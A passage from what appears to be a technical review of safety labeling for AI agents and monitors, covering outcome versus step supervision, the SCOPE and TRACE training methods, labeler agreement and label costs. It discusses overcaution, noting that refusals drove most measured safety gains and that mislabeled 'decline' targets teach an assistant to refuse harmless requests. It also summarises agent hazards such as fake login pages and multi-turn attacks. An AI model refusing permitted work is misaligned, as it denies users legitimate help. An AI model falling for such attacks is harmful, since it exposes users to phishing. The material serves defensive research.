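Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used such a label to train SCOPE, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They added hazards, such as fake login pages and deceptive pop-ups, to ordinary computer tasks. The agent could avoid these hazards and still finish the job. A program checked for forbidden actions after every step. The run's safety score was 0 if the program found any, even if the agent later repaired the damage, and 1 otherwise.

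Kang and colleagues used this one-bit label to choose examples for the agent to imitate, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. From 914 tasks with hazards, they kept 460 runs in which the agent noticed the danger, avoided it and completed the task. They added 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks and 81 hand-picked refusals of requests that were harmful or could only be completed unsafely.

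With filtering, the agent learns to imitate every step of a run that passes, including clumsy or unnecessary steps, and learns nothing from a run that fails. Unlike GRPO, filtering therefore doesn't penalize correct early steps in a failed run, but it doesn't reinforce them either.

Reinforcement learning came afterward and rewarded only the completion of ordinary tasks. It used a form of GRPO that divides each run's advantage by the number of steps in the run, so that long runs don't count for more than short ones. Every step in a run still gets the same share. In the earlier example, each decision in a failed six-step run would get $-0.75/6 = -0.125$.

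The table shows the effect of each kind of training data. OSWorld measures how many ordinary computer tasks an agent completes, and OS-BLIND measures how often it avoids causing harm when an innocent-sounding instruction leads to a dangerous situation.

| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-9B) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary runs | 49.0% | 6.7% |
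| Ordinary runs and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals account for nearly all of the safety gain, although they make up only 3% of the examples. The 460 runs selected with the safety label mainly helped the agent keep completing ordinary tasks. When Kang and colleagues replaced those runs with more refusals, the agent avoided about as many attacks but completed only 43.2% of ordinary tasks.

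OS-BLIND can't distinguish an agent that avoids a hazard and finishes the task from one that refuses or fails. Since refusals drove the improvement, some of the avoided attacks may be tasks that a better agent would have completed safely. The final stage, which rewarded only task success, lowered attack avoidance by only two points, so it did not undo the earlier safety training, at least over a fairly short period.

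### Whether steps need their own labels

Researchers have debated a similar choice for models that write out their reasoning before answering math problems. Outcome supervision scores the final answer, while process supervision scores each step. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) did influential early work on this question with language models.

In Lightman and colleagues' study, a model wrote many solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the one most likely to be right. Final answers could be labelled automatically to train the verifier, but labelling steps required people to read the reasoning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that labels on steps improved performance by about 8%, and estimates that this gain was about equal to that from training the original model with eight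 times the computing power.

That result favors step labels, but outcome labels also contain information about individual steps. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier to predict the final outcome from a partial solution. If many solutions share an opening and 10% of them succeed, the most accurate prediction for that opening is 0.1. A sharp fall in the prediction from one step to the next marks a likely mistake, even though no one labeled the step.

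The same averaging would help with the identical drafts from an IT department, ten in a hundred of which led to stolen passwords. A model trained on all the outcomes would learn that the draft carries a 10% risk. That estimate is useful to a monitor, but it doesn't show that writing the draft was wrong. An authorized employee who opens a payroll folder also makes a leak more likely, without doing anything wrong.

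*TRACE*, a training method unrelated to the safety work of the same name mentioned earlier, finds useful steps in a different way. It trains agents that search for answers, and it gives credit to a search when the result makes the known correct answer easier to predict. If $d_k$ measures how far a fixed copy of the model is from predicting that answer after $k$ tool calls, the next call earns

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

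A call that halves the distance gets a credit of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and one that leaves the distance unchanged gets zero. The total credit depends only on the starting and final distances, so an agent can't raise it just by making extra calls. The full method spreads credit over several calls and adds the usual reward for a correct answer. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on a difficult search benchmark from 7.2 to 35.6, but that comparison is with an untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much the credit method contributed. Safety training rarely has an equivalent of the known correct answer this method relies on.

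*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcome labels is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Coverage means, roughly, that the data include enough examples of the situations a good policy would reach and the actions it would choose. Outcome labels had seemed much harder to learn from because the number of possible runs grows so quickly with the number of steps. An agent that makes 20 choices between two actions can follow more than a million different paths, too many for a dataset to cover.

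The theorem concerns how much data the best possible method would need. It doesn't imply that GRPO or any other method uses outcome labels well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. A polynomial factor can also be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 50-step task might need 2,500 times as much data.

StepSafe's comparison doesn't settle the matter, even though whole-run credit came close to same-prefix credit. The reward for a whole replay depended on whether the monitor had intervened at the right time, so it already used the step annotations. The four versions shared out credit differently, but all of them relied on step labels.

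The coverage assumption is harder to meet for safety than for mathematics. Serious harm is rare, and data from ordinary use may contain almost no examples of an agent being stopped at the right moment. Outcome labels also miss harmful attempts that fail, and more data with the same kind of label won't correct that.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also proved that developers can create ideal step rewards if they can check outcomes or continue a run from any point. Developers would finish the task many times from just before and just after a step, and use the difference in average results as the step's reward. The Qwen Team similarly continued unsafe responses from every token to find where they became unsafe. For an agent, measuring the danger of a step this way means letting some runs cause the harm, so it is practical only in a simulation or an isolated test environment.

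## How reliably people and models can label each unit

Training on steps or prefixes works only if someone can label them consistently. Evidence is mixed on whether a single message is easier to label than a conversation, even though it takes less time to read.

### Whether larger units are harder

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho et al., 2026) reports labeling agreement for both whole conversations and single turns. Licensed psychologists labeled 662 simulated conversations, containing 9,348 turns, for signs that the user might harm themselves or others. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's α and Gwet's AC1, which both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's α was 0.79 for conversations and 0.60 for turns, which suggests that conversations were easier to label. Gwet's AC1 was 0.80 for conversations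 and 0.88 for turns, which suggests that turns were easier.

The two measures differ in how they allow for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which labelers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, both are (in large samples)

$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

With two possible labels and a share $\pi$ of "unsafe" labels, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is $\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2$ for α and $2\pi(1-\pi)$ for AC1. Suppose two people agree on 94% of items. If half of their labels are "unsafe", both measures are 0.88. If 10% are "unsafe", α falls to 0.67 and AC1 rises to 0.93.

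Three-quarters of the conversations were unsafe, but the share of unsafe turns was presumably much lower, since an unsafe conversation can contain many safe turns. AC1 is high for turns mostly because the psychologists agreed about the safe ones. The lower α is a better guide for anyone training a monitor, because it reflects how often the psychologists disagreed about the unsafe turns.

Agreement figures are even harder to compare across studies, because a ranking would reflect the measures and datasets more than the units. Raters in *LALM-as-a-Judge* reached an α of 0.85 on whole spoken dialogues, but every unsafe dialogue contained a turn written to be unsafe. The 74% agreement reported for AEGIS2.0 is a raw percentage, not corrected for chance.

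Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTutors*, measured agreement with Fleiss' κ on both single-turn and multi-turn tutoring examples. Agreement was about 0.05 lower on the multi-turn examples, which they attribute to uncertainty about when the risk emerged. The difference is small and concerns the timing of harm more than the length of the text.

### Values, attention and onset

Careful readers of the same conversation can still disagree about what counts as harm. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist did. When they used a majority vote instead, their automated detector's precision for harm to others fell from 0.84 to 0.55, while its results for self-harm barely changed. The detector's verdicts were the same both times, so many of the harm-to-others labels must have come from a minority of the psychologists. Changing the unit would not settle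 such disagreements, but DICES preserves them by keeping more than a hundred ratings per conversation.

Lapses of attention are a separate problem, and *LALM-as-a-Judge* comes close to isolating them. To create each unsafe dialogue, GPT-4o rewrote one turn of a harmless dialogue, and the other turns stayed the same. Five people rated 160 dialogues of three to ten turns each and recognized 97% of the unsafe ones, so they rarely overlooked the unsafe turn.

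Some model judges were less consistent. When Llama 3.1 8B read accurate transcripts, an unsafe turn lowered the safety score it gave by 0.46 on average, even at the severity it detected least well. But that drop changed by an average of 0.31 depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. With the same transcripts, Qwen2-Audio's drop changed by only 0.03, although it was also smaller, at 0.23. Ten turns is still a short conversation, and people may well lose focus over 200 turns.

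Labelers can also agree that a conversation is harmful but disagree about where the harm begins. Among 426 conversations that at least two psychologists considered unsafe, they placed the onset at the same turn in 61% of cases, one turn apart in 13% and further apart in 25%.

The detector built by Areias and colleagues recognized 92% of unsafe conversations but only 57% of unsafe turns. It raised its first flag after the labeled onset in about 35% of unsafe conversations and before it in only 2%. Some of that delay is probably real, but the labeling method also makes a detector look late. A turn counted as unsafe if even one psychologist judged it unsafe, so the labeled onset was always the earliest that any of them had chosen.

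### How instructions set the unit

Raters in *LALM-as-a-Judge* labeled whole dialogues because the researchers told them to consider every turn, "not only the last turn". The instructions also based severity on the worst content in the dialogue. Under this version of the maximum rule, a dialogue with one severe turn gets the same score as a dialogue with five. If the researchers had asked only about the last turn, the same raters would have produced message labels from the same recordings.

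If the audio and the transcript differed, unsafe content in either one counted. The instructions also warned against over-interpreting ambiguous wording, but raters still marked about 15% of the safe dialogues unsafe, so a warning evidently isn't enough to remove the bias that comes from looking for harm.

### Longer written definitions

Most safety categories are defined in a sentence or two, so labelers must settle difficult cases themselves. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested much longer definitions at Cisco. They wrote a "constitution" for each category, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. When models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, an AI system looked for the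 gap in the rules and drafted a change for a person to approve.

Each conversation gets two labels per category. The intent label records an attempt to cause harm or obtain harmful material, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the assistant refuses, only the intent is harmful. When a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse from it, the harm is only in the content. These labels would remove much of the ambiguity about Friday's conversation in the stalking case, where the user announced a harmful plan and the assistant refused to help. They don't identify the turn at which the harmful intent or content began.

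To measure consistency, Berlin and Swanda had six models label real ChatGPT conversations, 1,200 for each of three categories, and weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 22.9 conversations per thousand when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 0.4 per thousand when given the constitution. This 57-fold reduction was the largest improvement. On hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per thousand, well within the margin of error.

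Part of the gain in agreement may come from models flagging less, because the harassment constitution requires every element to be "unambiguously present" and two models that rarely flag anything can't disagree often. Consistent labels can also be wrong. Compared with human labels on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, labels based on the first version of the harassment constitution missed 65% of the positive cases, and those based on a revised version missed 48%.

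Berlin and Swanda also compared people with models by giving each group the full constitutions and 392 cases from HarmBench. The table shows how often three labelers did not all agree about intent.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 cases | Three models, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The harassment figures amount to about 17 cases for people and 15 for models, so they barely differ. The gap for non-violent crime is much larger, but the rule on piracy may explain most of it. People split on about 118 cases in that category. In about 100 similar cases involving copyrighted material, three of the four annotators in the full study didn't flag the request, although the constitution covers piracy. A reminder about that rule might have removed much of the gap.

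The HarmBench cases that Berlin and Swanda reproduce are also single requests, so this comparison tests attention to long rules. It doesn't show that models are better than people at following a conversation over many turns.

Even with longer rules, the strongest models disagreed 191 times about the real conversations. Only some of these disagreements were checked, and most of those were ambiguous. The models had relied on different provisions of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

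### One annotator and twenty models

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) combined human and model labels differently. They collected 43,851 snippets of conversation with the companion app Replika from screenshots on Reddit. Three models screened all of them, and three more screened the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had flagged. The researchers selected 1,595 snippets that four of the six models had flagged and 700 that five or six had flagged. After cleaning, 2,123 remained.

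One person assigned each conversation to one of eight categories of harm or to "no harm". Twenty models, including the six used for screening, did the same. Cohen's κ between the person's labels and the models' most common answer was 0.59. The person then revised the labels using the models' answers as a reference, and the researchers scored the same 20 models against the revised labels.

Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o. The models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. Manipulation was the hardest category, and no model reached 80% precision on it.

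These scores are hard to interpret because the models' own answers influenced the labels they were scored against. If the annotator changed a correct label to match a mistake that several models shared, every model that made it gained a point. Ren and colleagues could have measured this effect by also scoring the models against the original human labels. With only one annotator, they also couldn't measure how often two people would agree.

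Every harmless conversation in the benchmark was selected after at least four models had wrongly flagged it as harmful, so the false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary chat. The annotator never saw harm that most of the screening models missed, so the benchmark can't measure how much of it there was.

The definitions also contain a value judgment. The category for sexual behavior covers both unwanted advances and sexual conversations that the user enjoyed. This category makes up about 48% of the dataset, and some developers would label part of it harmless.

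### When a model writes the training labels

Developers now often have models label steps and prefixes because there are so many. *TRACE*, the safety method with the rewritten guard instruction, uses such labels to train an assistant to recognize attacks that develop over several turns. The researchers divided 4,900 conversations into 18,200 prefixes, each ending with a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each prefix a risk score from 1 to 5, which determined whether the assistant should answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. Claude judged only the prefix, so its labels don't depend on hindsight the way Xiong and colleagues' labels may.

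In the harmless conversations, the researchers kept the original replies as the correct answers. In the attacks, they replaced a reply with a safe refusal only if Claude's label was "decline". The original replies in the attacks came from the models under attack, and some were harmful, so the assistant could learn to copy a harmful reply if Claude missed an attack. If Claude wrongly chose "decline", the assistant learned to refuse a harmless message.

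The assistant next went through reinforcement learning with the same labels, while a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judged its answers. This stage partly protects against missed attacks, because a harmful answer loses a point even when the label is "answer fully", if the judge detects the harm. It does not protect against false alarms, because when the label is wrongly "decline", an empty refusal earns 1 point for this part of the reward and a useful, harmless answer loses a third of a point.

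Two graduate students checked a sample of 200 prefixes. Their choices of action agreed with each other at a weighted κ of 0.92 and with Claude's at 0.82 and 0.81. The researchers explain that a one-point difference in the risk score can change the action. The difference between 3 and 4 matters especially because, in the attack data, it decides whether the original reply is kept or replaced with a refusal.

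A sample of 200 is useful for finding common errors but not rare ones. If one label in a hundred were wrong in a particular way, the sample would have a 13% chance of containing no examples of that error, even though the full dataset would contain about 180. Checking only the labels on which several models disagree takes less work, but it misses the errors the models share.

Testing the trained assistant can reveal the combined effect of many small labeling errors. In one test, the assistant fully answered 93.2% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts before training. This fell to 85.8% after the imitation stage and recovered to 93.0% after reinforcement learning. The attack success rate, averaged over seven kinds of attack, fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The labels were evidently good enough to be useful, though these tests can't show which were wrong.

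### What labels cost

Published figures rarely include a price per label, but they allow some comparison of the work involved. Labeling every turn requires more decisions from a person but little extra reading, because labeling a conversation already requires reading all of it. The psychologists' conversations averaged 14 turns, so labeling each turn takes an average of 14 decisions per conversation instead of one.

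The work of labeling every turn can limit what researchers collect. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, participants annotated every turn, and only 38 of 200 conversations ran past six turns, which the researchers attribute to the workload. But participants also had to write an ideal reply and compare three others at each turn, so a simple safety label would take much less effort.

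A model that labels each prefix of a conversation separately rereads the earlier turns every time, unless the system reuses earlier computation. For a conversation of 14 equally long turns, it reads $1+2+\dots+14=105$ turns, 7.5 times as many as it would to label the whole conversation once. *TRACE* calls the cost of such labels considerable but gives no amount.

Screening with models reduces human work but requires many more model calls. Ren and colleagues used about 157,600 model classifications to choose 2,295 conversations, about 5% of the original collection, for a person to read. Labeling users probably takes the most work, since a reviewer may have months of activity to read.

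### A record that works for several units

Developers can avoid many of these problems by recording the parts of a judgment separately. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of requests that include images, does this in part. Annotators judged each request and each candidate answer separately, and could mark the diagnostic fields "uncertain". Two annotators agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 decisions to allow, warn, review or refuse. Only 518 of their 4,032 disagreements were between "warn" and "review", and the rest involved "allow" or "refuse".

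A fuller record would contain the judged span, the visible context, the actor whose conduct is being judged, the verdict and the onset. Part of the stalking case might look like this:

| Judged span | Visible context | Actor | Verdict | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday's question about the route | Wednesday's conversation so far | User | Safe | None |
| Friday's prompt | Friday's conversation so far | User | Unsafe | Friday's prompt |
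| Friday's reply | Friday's conversation | Assistant | Safe | None |
| All three conversations | All three conversations | User | Unsafe | Between Monday's first question and Friday's prompt |

The last onset is a range because nobody knows when the user formed the plan. A range also suits ordinary conversations, because the psychologists often chose different turns. Developers should also record whether a person or a model wrote each label, so they can check the two kinds separately.

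With these records, software can compute separate conversation labels for the user and the assistant by applying the maximum rule to the turn labels. Harm that appears only across conversations, as in the last row, still needs a new judgment, which developers should add to the earlier rows without replacing them.

Developers need to check labels converted to smaller units against human labels. If about 10% of the converted labels are wrong, a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. Developers should also draw extra samples where conversion is likely to fail, such as refusals in unsafe conversations and the turns just before a conversation becomes unsafe. The people checking the labels should see the same context as the original labelers but not the converted labels, which could influence their answers.
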